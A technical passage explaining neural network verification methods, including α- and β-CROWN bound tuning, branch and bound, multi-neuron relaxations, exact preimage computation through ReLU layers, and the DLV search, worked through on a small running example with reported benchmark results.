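*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as variables and optimises them, a method now known as α-CROWN. The verifier computes the lower bound and its gradient with respect to every slope, takes a small step that raises the bound, and resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. In the example, lowering the larger slope raises the bound until both slopes reach 0. The verifier can stop after any step because the slopes at every step give a sound bound.

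If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program over the triangles. Tuning the slopes can give a tighter bound than that program because l and u for later neurons also depend on the slopes in earlier layers. As l and u tighten, the triangles shrink. The linear program has to take l and u as given, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear.

However, tuning does not help prove y ≤ 2.5. The bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 uses only upper lines, which have no adjustable slope, so its maximum stays at 3.

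### Splitting neurons into cases

Branch and bound divides a problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Splitting a ReLU neuron at z = 0 makes it linear in both cases and removes its relaxation error. For the running network, the verifier can split the first neuron and then, where necessary, the second:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value on the box |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2 | 3 |
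| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1 | 3 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

The first split proves y ≤ 2.5 when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 but leaves a bound of 3 when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The bound reaches 3 at (1, 1), where the second neuron's output is 0 but its upper line gives 1. Splitting the second neuron in this case lowers the bound to 2. The three resulting cases cover the whole box, so y ≤ 2.5 holds.

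In a larger network, the verifier keeps a list of open cases. It removes a case once the bound proves the property there and stops if it finds a real counterexample. Otherwise, it picks an open case and splits it on another neuron. The worst-case number of cases is 2ᴺ, the same as for exact star sets.

Bounds that are quick to compute can be worth using even if they lead to more cases. Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with an older one that solves a linear program for every case. On an easy set of problems for a CIFAR-10 network, where neither ran out of time, the older verifier averaged 585 cases and 522.5 seconds. Theirs averaged 2,589 cases but only 11.9 seconds, because a graphics processor can bound hundreds of cases together.

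### Keeping the split constraints

Plain back-substitution uses the sign of a split neuron to choose its line, but then evaluates the final linear function on the whole box. When both pre-activations are at least 0, y = 2x₁, which has a minimum of −2 on the box. But these two sign conditions imply x₁ ≥ |x₂|, so y is never negative in this case. Plain back-substitution could not prove even y ≥ −0.5 here, and there is no neuron left to split.

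Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with plain linear bounds is incomplete because it discards the constraints introduced by case splitting. Their verifier therefore sends cases it cannot settle to a linear-programming solver, which keeps those constraints.

β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced, puts the constraints into the bound itself. Since x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both non-negative in this case, subtracting non-negative multiples of them can only lower the value:

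y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂), for any β₁, β₂ ≥ 0.

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, which proves y ≥ 0. Every allowed choice of slopes and β gives a sound bound, and the verifier tunes both by gradient ascent.

The multipliers can also show that a case contains no inputs. The earlier function T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), now on [−1, 1], has such a case when the first neuron is off and the second is on, since this requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1/2. Plain substitution does not detect the conflict and gives a maximum of 6, from the formula 2 − 4x at x = −1. Adding β₁(−x) + β₂(x − 1/2) with β₂ = β₁ + 4 turns the upper bound into −β₁/2. This falls without limit as β₁ grows, so the case must be empty.

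Once every unstable neuron has been split, the network is linear in each case, and optimal multipliers give the same answer as a linear program, so branch and bound is complete. Wang and colleagues measured speedups of up to three orders of magnitude over branch and bound with linear programs on a common CIFAR-10 benchmark.

### Splitting the input region

A verifier can also divide the input box. Halving the running example's box along x₁ gives y ≤ 4/3 on the left half and y ≤ 8/3 on the right. Since 8/3 is above 2.5, the verifier cuts the right half again at x₁ = 1/2, which gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. The three boxes together prove y ≤ 2.5. Each cut can tighten the bounds on many neurons at once, and since the pieces are still boxes, the verifier needs no multipliers.

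The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks, while verifiers for image networks usually split neurons instead.

The two kinds of splitting also differ in completeness. If a property holds with some margin, input splitting proves it once the boxes are small enough, because the relaxation error shrinks with the box. Without a margin, input splitting may never finish. For example, the property y ≤ 2 is true, but on a square of side h at the corner (1, 1), the second pre-activation ranges over [−h, h] and the bound is 2 + h/2, which exceeds 2 however small the square is. Neuron splitting proves y ≤ 2 with the three cases in the table.

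### Choosing the next split

Splitting a poorly chosen neuron doubles the work and barely improves the bound. A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes a few of BaBSR's best candidates, computes the bounds after splitting each one, and picks the one that improves the bound most. FSB takes more computation per choice, but each choice is better informed.

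When a proof fails, Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, examine the input where the lower bound on the safety margin is smallest. The bound is linear in the input, so its minimum over a box is at a corner, which the verifier can find from the signs of the coefficients. The verifier runs the real network on that corner. If the property fails there, the corner is a true counterexample. Otherwise the failure comes from the relaxation's error, and the verifier looks for the neuron that contributes most to it.

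For each unstable neuron whose upper line is in use, the score is the gap between that line and the ReLU at the corner, multiplied by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound. The score excludes errors from lower lines because tuning the slopes can already reduce them.

In the running example, the margin is 2.5 − y, and its lower bound is 0.5 − x₁. This bound is smallest at x₁ = 1, and the rule sets x₂ = −1 because the bound does not depend on x₂. The real output at (1, −1) is 2, so the property holds there. The first pre-activation is 0, where the upper line is 1 too high, and the second is 2, where the line is exact, so the rule splits the first neuron. In the case that remains open, the worst corner is (1, 1), where the rule picks the second neuron. These are the splits in the table above.

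Li and colleagues added the rule to an existing verifier that combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB on four image networks. The table gives the mean number of branches and the mean time per problem.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
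| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

The new rule did very well on the deep network but needed over 50% more branches than BaBSR on the wide one. The two rules' median branch counts were almost the same on every network, so a few hard problems account for most of the differences in the means. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and was fastest on three.

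Among the Base network problems that both versions solved, the version that left out the lower-line errors used a mean of 578 branches, while the version that counted both kinds of error used 43,855.

### Constraints on several neurons at once

Researchers call the gap that remains even with triangles the convex relaxation barrier. Zelazny and colleagues show where it comes from in the running example. The first neuron's upper line touches its ReLU at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second neuron's upper line touches its ReLU at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). At each of these points, one line is exact and the other is 1 too high. Their sum, x₁ + 2, is therefore at least 1 above y everywhere on the box. The best bound with the same slope, x₁ + 1, gives y ≤ 2 without any splitting.

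To find the missing 1, the verifier has to consider both neurons together. For any ReLU, a − z/2 = |z|/2. Adding the two neurons gives

(a₁ − z₁/2) + (a₂ − z₂/2) = (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2 ≤ 1,

because the pre-activations lie in the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. Bounding the two terms on the left separately would only give 2.

For a whole layer, Zelazny and colleagues find the smallest gap with a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables record which ReLUs are on. Solving such a program can take exponential time, but each one covers only a single layer of ReLUs. In a deeper example that includes the running network's two neurons, the method lowers the output bound from 6.6 to 6, which is exact.

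They also tested a less compute-intensive version, which solves one such program per bound, on 1,000 images for each of four MNIST networks. It proved robustness in 2,378 cases but took about 5.6 times as long as their implementation of α-CROWN, which proved 1,087. PRIMA, an existing method that uses joint constraints, proved 2,183.

Joint constraints require a lot of computation because there are so many possible combinations. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) consider constraints that add or subtract the terms aₖ − λₖzₖ of a group of d neurons, where λₖ is the slope of one of the neuron's lines. Such a group has 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations, excluding constraints on single neurons: 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

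They therefore build joint constraints for only two or three neurons. The verifier uses a score adapted from a branching rule to select a layer, and then the neurons in that layer whose relaxation seems to matter most. It bounds each combination separately for every on/off pattern of the chosen neurons and keeps the weakest bound, which is valid for all patterns.

Shmuel and Katz added this step to Marabou, a verifier that grew out of Reluplex, and ran it once at the start of each of 344 robustness problems on MNIST. With a limit of 14,100 seconds per problem, Marabou solved 301, compared with 202 when it used only single-neuron bounds. When it built joint constraints for nearly all neurons, it solved only 94, mostly because the computation took too long. On one group of 36 problems, though, the version with constraints for nearly all neurons solved all 36 and the partial version solved 29,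 so the extra constraints can help.

### Adjustable lines for other functions

Functions such as GELU, which many language models use, are curved, so both the upper and the lower line can have an adjustable slope. But each change of slope requires a new offset that keeps the line on the correct side of the curve. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, compute it directly. For a function g and a slope m, the smallest valid offset for an upper line is

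b(m) = max over z in [l, u] of (g(z) − mz).

The line mz + b(m) is sound for every m, so the verifier can tune the slope freely. For sigmoid and tanh, the maximum has a closed form, as it did for zonotopes. For functions without one, the method uses a limit on how fast g can change to enclose g between two piecewise linear functions, once, before tuning starts. It can then find each new offset by checking only the ends of the segments.

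On an MNIST network with the function z·tanh(z), this method proved robustness for 86 of 100 images, compared with 9 for α-CROWN and 11 for an earlier method for general functions. It took almost twice as long as α-CROWN. For GELU, which α-CROWN handles with hand-designed linear bounds, the gap was smaller, at 75 to 70. Gains were also smaller on CIFAR-10, where none of these methods proved any case for z·tanh(z).

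Splitting also helps with smooth functions, because the lines fit more closely on shorter intervals. Shi and colleagues compute a table of split points before verification starts, since neither zero nor the midpoint is always a good place to split. Each point in the table minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines over the two resulting intervals. To choose which neuron to split, they estimate the bound each possible split would give. For this estimate they substitute the neuron's stored linear bounds in terms of the input, which skips the layers in between.

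They tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 problems for a small network with sine activations, after removing problems that plain CROWN could solve. Tuned lines without splitting proved 4 problems. Splitting at midpoints with an adapted BaBSR rule proved 9, the new rule for choosing neurons raised this to 56, and adding the table of split points raised it to 60.

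## Pulling an output set back through exact layer inverses

A backward analysis, unlike back-substitution, starts from a set of outputs and computes its preimage. The verifier can pull back the acceptable set Y and check that the preimage contains the whole input region X, or it can pull back the forbidden outputs and check that the preimage does not intersect X. The two tests are equivalent because every input in X maps either inside Y or outside it. When the preimage consists of many pieces, the second test is usually easier because the verifier can check each piece separately, whereas the first requires showing that the pieces together cover X.

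### Why a layer needs no inverse function

ReLU has no inverse function because it maps both −1 and −5 to 0. An output set still has a preimage under a layer f, which is the set of all inputs x for which f(x) lies in the output set. Checking whether x is in the preimage only requires computing f(x). If the output set is defined by constraints on y, substituting f(x) for y gives the constraints on x that define the preimage.

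Two rules extend this from one layer to a network, and Matoba and Fleuret (2020), in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, prove both. The preimage under a composition is the preimage of a preimage, taken from the last layer to the first:

(f₂ ∘ f₁)⁻¹(Y) = f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(Y)).

The preimage of a union is exactly the union of the preimages, so a verifier can pull back each piece of a set separately. If the step through each layer is exact, no error builds up with depth.

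### The affine step

A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, Cy ≤ d. It may extend to infinity. Substituting y = Wx + b gives C(Wx + b) ≤ d, or

CWx ≤ d − Cb.

The preimage is therefore again a polyhedron, with the same number of inequalities, and computing it takes only matrix products. The inverse of W appears nowhere. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, give the example y = −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2 with outputs between 2 and 3. Here W is a single row, which has no inverse, but the preimage is simply the infinite band

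0 ≤ −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ ≤ 1.

Some of the new inequalities may be redundant. If they contradict one another, the preimage is empty.

### The piecewise-linear step

ReLU acts as one affine map where a neuron is on and as another where it is off. For a layer of n neurons, the verifier divides the space of pre-activations into cells Pⱼ, one for each activation pattern, so that the activation function α equals a single affine map αⱼ on each cell. ReLU has 2ⁿ cells. Substitution works inside each of them, which gives

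α⁻¹(Y) = the union over all j of Pⱼ ∩ αⱼ⁻¹(Y).

Forets and Schilling distinguish two cases. If αⱼ is constant with value c, the preimage contains the whole cell when c lies in Y and none of it otherwise. This happens with ReLU in the cell where every neuron is off, where c is the zero vector. If αⱼ is injective (it sends different points to different values), the verifier substitutes as in the affine step and keeps the part of the result that lies in the cell.

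Cells with some neurons on and others off fit neither description, because ReLU preserves some coordinates there and sets the rest to zero. The algorithm uses substitution for these cells too. This is correct because a point z of Pⱼ is in the preimage exactly when αⱼ(z) is in Y, whether or not αⱼ is injective.

The band above shows what this step can do to a set. Suppose it describes the post-activations a₁ and a₂ of two ReLU neurons, so that 0 ≤ −0.46a₁ + 0.32a₂ ≤ 1. The four cells then give:

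- With both neurons on, the preimage is the part of the band where z₁ and z₂ are positive.
- With only the second on, the condition is 0 ≤ 0.32z₂ ≤ 1, so z₂ is at most 3.125 and z₁ can be any number up to 0.
- With only the first on, the condition requires −0.46z₁ ≥ 0, which no positive z₁ satisfies, so this part is empty.
- With both off, the output is (0, 0), which lies in the band, so the whole quadrant belongs to the preimage.

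A thin band has become a set that includes a quarter of the plane.

### The algorithm and its origin

For a whole network, Forets and Schilling alternate the two steps:

1. Write the output set as a list of polyhedra.
2. Pull each polyhedron back through the last layer's activation function, cell by cell, and discard the empty results.
3. Pull each remaining piece back through that layer's affine map.
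4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer until the pieces are sets of inputs.

A linear program can check whether a piece is empty. A piece is also eliminated if the preceding layer cannot produce any vector in it. In one of the paper's examples, a two-dimensional classifier, one piece contains only vectors that ReLU never outputs, so the next step removes it.

The idea is much older than the widespread use of ReLU. Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, pulled unions of polyhedra back through networks to obtain readable rules about which inputs lead to which outputs. Networks at the time mostly used the sigmoid, which Maire's algorithm replaces with straight segments. It splits any segment that is not accurate enough at the point of greatest error. Forets and Schilling reproduced the algorithm in the slides for their talk.

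Using more segments can make the extracted rules as faithful as needed. But with any finite number of segments, the result is the exact preimage for a slightly different network, so the verifier can't use it to prove anything about the original without accounting for the difference. This difference disappears if the activation function is already piecewise linear. Forets and Schilling note that Maire's method and its successors made assumptions that exclude ReLU, such as bounded activation values or an activation function that takes every real value. Their version drops these assumptions and avoids some redundant inequalities, because in a constant cell it only tests whether c lies in Y.

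### The running example

To prove y ≤ 2.5, the verifier pulls back {y ≥ 2.5}. The last affine map turns this set into a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2.5. The ReLU step then splits it into four cases, and the first affine map expresses each case in terms of the inputs.

| Neurons on | Condition on pre-activations | Condition on inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2.5 | x₁ ≥ 1.25 and x₁ > \|x₂\| |
| First only | z₁ ≥ 2.5 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.5 and x₁ ≤ x₂ |
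| Second only | z₂ ≥ 2.5 | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2.5 and x₁ ≤ −x₂ |
| Neither | 0 ≥ 2.5 | none |

In the input box, x₁ is at most 1, and x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are at most 2. None of the three non-empty polyhedra intersects the box, so the property holds. Because the set also included y = 2.5, this proves the slightly stronger bound y < 2.5.

The same calculation also works for a false property, such as y ≤ 1.5. Replacing 2.5 with 1.5 and 1.25 with 0.75 gives three polyhedra that all intersect the box. Together they cover 9/64 of it, about 14%, and contain every counterexample. The zonotope and the approximate star could not decide this property because their output ranges reached 3.

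Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through an example that pulls back the acceptable outputs. Their network adds a second hidden layer, also of two neurons, to the running example, and the acceptable set is y₁ ≥ y₂. Pulling this set back gives four polyhedra in the first hidden layer and 16 at the input. The 16 input polyhedra cover the whole input box, which proves the property.

### Which layers can be inverted

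Whether a layer is invertible is a separate question from whether a verifier can compute its preimages exactly as polyhedra. The table covers both questions for a layer with n neurons.

| Layer | Inverse function? | Inputs behind one output vector | Preimage of a polyhedron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine, W square and invertible | Yes | One point | One polyhedron |
| Affine, fewer outputs than inputs | No | None, or an unbounded set | One polyhedron |
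| Affine, more outputs than inputs | On its range, if W has full rank | At most one point, if W has full rank | One polyhedron, possibly empty |
| Sigmoid or tanh | On its range | At most one point | Usually a curved set |
| Leaky ReLU | Yes | One point | Up to 2ⁿ polyhedra |
| ReLU | No | None, one point or an unbounded set | Up to 2ⁿ polyhedra |
| Max-pooling over m values | No | An unbounded set | Up to m polyhedra |

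**Sigmoid.** The sigmoid always increases, so it has an inverse on its range, the numbers strictly between 0 and 1:

σ⁻¹(v) = ln(v/(1 − v)).

To pull an interval back, the verifier applies this formula to both ends, so [0.5, 0.9] becomes [0, 2.2]. It must first remove any values outside the sigmoid's range, so [0.9, 1.2] becomes everything from 2.2 upwards. Thrun built a method on such interval steps that alternates backward and forward passes to tighten the intervals. Sloping faces can become curved when pulled back. For example, the condition a₁ ≤ a₂/2 turns into z₁ ≤ −ln(1 + 2e^(−z₂)), which has a curved boundary. The preimage is then no longer a polyhedron, which makes the sigmoid harder to handle exactly than ReLU, even though it is easier to invert.

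Leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small positive slope such as 0.01. It is injective, and its inverse divides negative numbers by the slope. The inverse keeps bounded sets bounded but can stretch them greatly, since with a slope of 0.01 an output of −1 comes from an input of −100. If every weight matrix is also invertible, the whole network has an inverse, which allows other methods of proof.

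Under ReLU, the preimage of a positive number is the number itself, and the preimage of 0 is the set of all numbers less than or equal to 0.

*An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) gives a formula that assigns negative numbers the same ReLU preimage as zero, the half-line (−∞, 0]. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the preimage of a negative number is empty. A verifier that follows the formula literally would keep inputs that are not in the true preimage.

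Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, describe how a layer with n inputs, n neurons and an invertible weight matrix W collapses parts of its input space. The hyperplanes on which one pre-activation is zero divide the input space into 2ⁿ full-dimensional sectors. Only the sector in which every neuron is on keeps its dimension, and the layer flattens the other 2ⁿ − 1 onto the boundary of the set of non-negative vectors.

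The inputs behind a point a on that boundary are W⁻¹(a − b) minus any nonnegative multiples of the columns of W⁻¹ that belong to neurons with output 0. In the running example, these columns are (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2). For a = (2, 0), W⁻¹(a − b) is (1, 1) and the second neuron's output is 0, so the preimage is the ray of points (1 − t, 1 + t) with t ≥ 0. All of these inputs give y = 2, but only (1, 1) lies in the box.

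A max-pooling layer outputs the largest value in each group and discards the others. If max(u, v) = 3, then either u = 3 and v ≤ 3, or v = 3 and u ≤ 3. No function can recover the discarded value, but these two cases describe the preimage completely. Since max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v), a verifier can also treat the layer as a combination of affine and ReLU steps, as Matoba and Fleuret do.

**Weight matrices that change the dimension.** Computing the preimage needs no special rule when W changes the dimension. If W has fewer outputs than inputs, it maps some input directions to zero, and a non-empty preimage extends to infinity along them. In the last layer of the running network, for example, the points satisfying a₁ + a₂ = 2.5 form a whole line. If W has more outputs than inputs, most output vectors do not correspond to any input, so the preimage can be empty. For example, if both outputs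 of the map from x to (x, −x) must be at least 1, substitution gives x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1, which no x satisfies.

**Other layers.** Matoba and Fleuret observe that average pooling, like convolution, is affine. A residual block, which adds its input x to W₂ReLU(W₁x), becomes affine once the activation pattern is fixed, so the cell-by-cell method applies. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, does not preserve polyhedra. But the largest score always gets the largest probability, so a verifier can leave softmax out when only the predicted class matters.

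### How the number of pieces grows

If the activation function has b linear pieces, a layer of n neurons has up to bⁿ cells. Each polyhedron can split into as many as bⁿ polyhedra at every layer, so k layers can produce on the order of b^(kn). Two ReLU layers of 25 neurons each can produce 2⁵⁰ polyhedra, which is more than 10¹⁵.

Forward propagation has the same worst case, but Forets and Schilling report that the number of pieces often grows only moderately going forward and much faster going backward. They suspect unbounded sets are the reason. A small input box leaves many neurons stable, whereas a polyhedron that extends to infinity can cross a large share of the cells. In their experiments on networks with many neurons per layer, listing every cell was infeasible, and most of the sets they computed were empty.

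One response is to approximate the preimage from outside or inside instead of computing it exactly. Another is to change the order of the search. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) enumerates the polyhedral regions of the input space one by one instead of going layer by layer. The result is still exact, and the tool can report an unsafe region as soon as it finds one.

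Hybrid zonotopes avoid the list of pieces. Zhang and Xu build a set that pairs each starting state in a bounded domain with the state a recurrent network produces from it some steps later. Restricting the later state to a target set and keeping only the starting states gives the exact preimage within the domain. The same set also gives the forward image if the starting state is restricted instead. Each unstable neuron adds four continuous generators, one binary generator and three equations.

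Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) compute exact one-step preimages for control systems with a ReLU network in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*. They use a mixed-integer linear program to give a necessary and sufficient condition for such a system to avoid an unsafe region in finite time.

### Reusing a preimage over many time steps

A verifier can use one preimage to answer several questions. Matoba and Fleuret do this for a collision avoidance network that, like the ACAS Xu networks, chooses one of five advisories. Its only inputs are the position and angle of the other aircraft. They want to know which states the aircraft can reach if the pilot follows the advice.

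An earlier method divides the state space into small cells and determines which advisories the network can give in each. A cell that straddles a decision boundary counts under several advisories, so the method includes states that the aircraft can never reach. With 40 divisions per dimension, 5.1% of the cells had corners with different advisories. With 200 divisions, 1.0% still did, and errors from such cells can compound over the roughly 40 time steps of an encounter.

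Matoba and Fleuret instead compute the preimage of each advisory once. At every time step, they intersect the five preimages with the states reached so far and apply the aircraft's dynamics to each part. This removes the error introduced by the grid, though any approximation in the dynamics remains. They conjecture that computing a preimage takes about as much computation as verifying one property, but in the worst case both grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The preimages they plotted came from a network with 16 neurons and an accuracy of about 96%, and they fixed the angle to leave two inputs.

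### Finding out how a network extrapolates

Forets and Schilling also used preimages to study what a network had learned. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three ReLU neurons on 100 samples of the parabola x²/20, with x between −20 and 20. The parabola's values on that interval lie between 0 and 20. They then asked which inputs produce outputs between 100 and 105.

| | Negative inputs | Positive inputs |
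|---|---|---|
| Network | [−80.88, −77.35] | [68.46, 71.48] |
| True parabola | [−45.83, −44.72] | [44.72, 45.83] |

As with the parabola, the network's large outputs come from one interval on each side of zero. But both intervals are much too far out, and they are not symmetric about zero. A forward analysis could also have revealed this, but only if someone already knew to look near −80 and 70. The backward analysis starts from the outputs, so nobody has to guess where to look.

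The published weights, rounded to two decimals, explain the result. No neuron switches on or off above about x = 13 or below about x = −11, so the network's output follows a straight line on each side, roughly 1.65x − 13.6 on the right and −1.41x − 9.6 on the left, while the parabola keeps getting steeper. The network returns about 61 at x = 45 and about 54 at x = −45, but the true value at both points is 101. A ReLU network with finitely many neurons must eventually become linear, so more training samples from the same range would not make it follow the parabola indefinitely.

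The same method proved that this network never outputs a negative number, for any real input. Pulling back {y ≤ 0} through the last layer gives

1.92a₁ + 1.01a₂ + 0.83a₃ ≤ −0.33.

All three coefficients are positive and ReLU outputs are never negative, so no post-activations satisfy this inequality. The preimage is already empty at the last hidden layer, so the proof covers an unbounded set of inputs without using the earlier layers.

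## Choosing and searching regions inside hidden layers

An exact preimage can split into more polyhedra than a verifier can handle. A verifier can avoid this by choosing a region in each hidden layer, testing activation vectors in it one at a time, and pulling back only those that lead to a wrong output. Huang and colleagues built a tool called DLV (Deep Learning Verification) on this idea in 2016 and ran it on image classifiers with up to 138 million parameters. The search is now mostly of historical interest, but its explicit conditions on how the region in one layer must relate to the region in the next let us work out which of its verdicts are proofs.

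### Safety of a region in a hidden layer

DLV takes one input x and checks whether nearby inputs get the same class. Let Rₖ be a region in layer k that contains the activations of x. The network is safe on Rₖ if the remaining layers give every activation vector in Rₖ the same class as x. In layer 0, this is ordinary robustness around x. In a hidden layer, the definition depends only on the later layers, so it also covers vectors that no input produces.

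The network in the running example outputs a number y, and we define its two classes as y ≤ 2.5 and y > 2.5. The input x = (1, 0) gives the hidden activations (1, 1). Let R₁ be the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] around this point. The network is safe on the input box, where y never exceeds 2, but not on R₁, where the corner (2, 2) gives y = 4.

Huang and colleagues assume that a human observer would put all the activations in Rₖ in the same class. A reader asked in a 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”*, how anyone could judge this for a vector of hidden activations. A proof about inputs doesn't require that judgment, because only the input region needs a meaning that people can agree on. A hidden region can be any set that meets the conditions below. The same reader correctly objected that a result covers only one input and its surroundings, but this limit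 applies to every robustness proof around a single image.

### Steps, ladders and zero variation

DLV tests a finite selection of points in the region and moves between them in small steps, which Huang and colleagues call manipulations. A step adds a fixed amount, the span, to some neurons and subtracts it from others. Each step also defines a box that has the start and end of the step as opposite corners. The definitions build on these boxes:

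- The steps available at a point are valid if the point lies in the interior of their combined boxes. From (1, 1), the four diagonal steps (±1, ±1) are valid, since their boxes fill the square R₁. Horizontal and vertical steps alone are not, because their boxes are just line segments.
- A ladder is a chain of steps that starts at the activations of x and ends when the next step would leave the region.
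- A set of ladders is complete if it branches into every valid step at every point, and covering if the boxes along the ladders cover the whole region.
- The region has zero variation if the class never changes along any ladder in a complete and covering set. Huang and colleagues then call the network safe with respect to the manipulations.
- A step is minimal if no finer step leads to an intermediate point whose class differs from the classes at both ends.

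A step is minimal if every point along it has the same class as one of its ends. Suppose a one-dimensional region [0, 1] belongs to class A except for the points between 0.4 and 0.6, which belong to class B. The step from 0 to 1 is not minimal, because both ends are in A and the point 0.5 is in B. The step from 0 to 0.5 is minimal, because every point along it is in A or B, the classes of its two ends. The class changes along this step, but the search detects the change when it tests 0.5. If a step is minimal, testing its two ends is enough to detect any change of class in between.

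### How regions in neighbouring layers must fit together

Huang and colleagues place three conditions on the regions:

1. Rₖ is a set of activation vectors of layer k.
2. Rₖ contains the activations of x.
3. Rₖ₋₁ ⊆ ψₖ(Rₖ), where ψₖ maps from layer k back to layer k−1.

Conditions 1 and 2 only put the region in the right place. Condition 3 links the layers, and it runs backward: the region in layer k, mapped back, must cover the region in layer k−1. Huang and colleagues suggest using the inverse function of the layer map for ψₖ. For a ReLU layer, which has none, one can take ψₖ(Rₖ) to be the preimage fₖ⁻¹(Rₖ). By the definition of a preimage,

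Rₖ₋₁ ⊆ fₖ⁻¹(Rₖ) ⇔ fₖ(a) ∈ Rₖ for every a in Rₖ₋₁ ⇔ fₖ(Rₖ₋₁) ⊆ Rₖ.

The last expression is the forward covering condition, so the backward and forward conditions are equivalent when the preimage is a true preimage. A verifier can then check whichever is easier.

In the running example, the preimage of the square R₁ is the set x₁ + |x₂| ≤ 2, a wedge that opens to the left from its tip at (2, 0). It contains the input box, and its boundary touches the box at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the square is shrunk to [0, 1.9] × [0, 1.9], its preimage no longer contains the whole input box, because the input (1, 1) produces the activations (2, 0).

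The equivalence can fail if ψₖ is not the preimage. For a single ReLU, if ψ returns only the non-negative numbers, unchanged, then no region Rₖ can meet the condition for Rₖ₋₁ = [−1, 1], because ψ never returns a negative number. This makes the condition too strict but causes no false proofs. If ψ also returns negative numbers unchanged, the backward condition holds for Rₖ₋₁ = Rₖ = [−2, −1], yet ReLU maps all of Rₖ₋₁ to 0, which lies outside Rₖ. A proof that relied on this ψ would be invalid. To rule out false proofs, ψₖ(Rₖ) must contain only points that the layer maps into Rₖ.

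### Three theorems and the route back to the input

Huang and colleagues prove three theorems about these definitions.

**Theorem 1.** If the network is safe on Rₖ, it is also safe on Rₖ with respect to any set of manipulations, because the ladders contain only points of Rₖ, all of which have the class of x.

**Theorem 2.** If the manipulations are minimal, the converse also holds, so zero variation implies that the network is safe on all of Rₖ. The boxes cover the region, so every point of Rₖ lies in the box of some step. Both ends of that step have the same class as x, and minimality rules out any point in the box whose class differs from that of both ends.

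**Theorem 3.** Suppose that the steps in layer k refine those in layer k−1, meaning that for every step in layer k−1, some chain of steps in layer k leads from the image of its start to the image of its end. Then zero variation in layer k implies zero variation in layer k−1, because a class that never changes along the chain is the same at both ends.

The covering condition also means that if the network is safe on Rₖ, it is safe on Rₖ₋₁, because layer k maps every point of Rₖ₋₁ into Rₖ.

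There are now two ways to get from a search in layer k to a result about the input region R₀. The verifier can apply Theorem 2 in layer k and follow the covering condition back:

zero variation in layer k → safe on Rₖ → safe on Rₖ₋₁ → … → safe on R₀.

Or it can follow the refined steps back with Theorem 3 and apply Theorem 2 at the end:

zero variation in layer k → zero variation in layer k−1 → … → zero variation in layer 0 → safe on R₀.

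Each route needs minimal steps in one layer. Without them, the second route still leads back to layer 0, but it proves only that finitely many inputs have the same class.

### The algorithm

DLV works through the layers from a starting layer that the user chooses:

1. Choose a region Rₖ that meets the three conditions.
2. Choose steps in layer k that refine the steps in layer k−1.
3. Search the ladders for a change of class.
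4. If the search finds none, record that Rₖ is safe with respect to these steps and go on to layer k+1.
5. If it finds one, try to map the activation vector back to an input. Stop when this produces a real counterexample or when the search reaches the output layer.

Verification continues after a layer has passed because a pass depends on which points the search tested. The next layer's steps are meant to be at least as fine, so they may reveal a change of class that the earlier steps missed.

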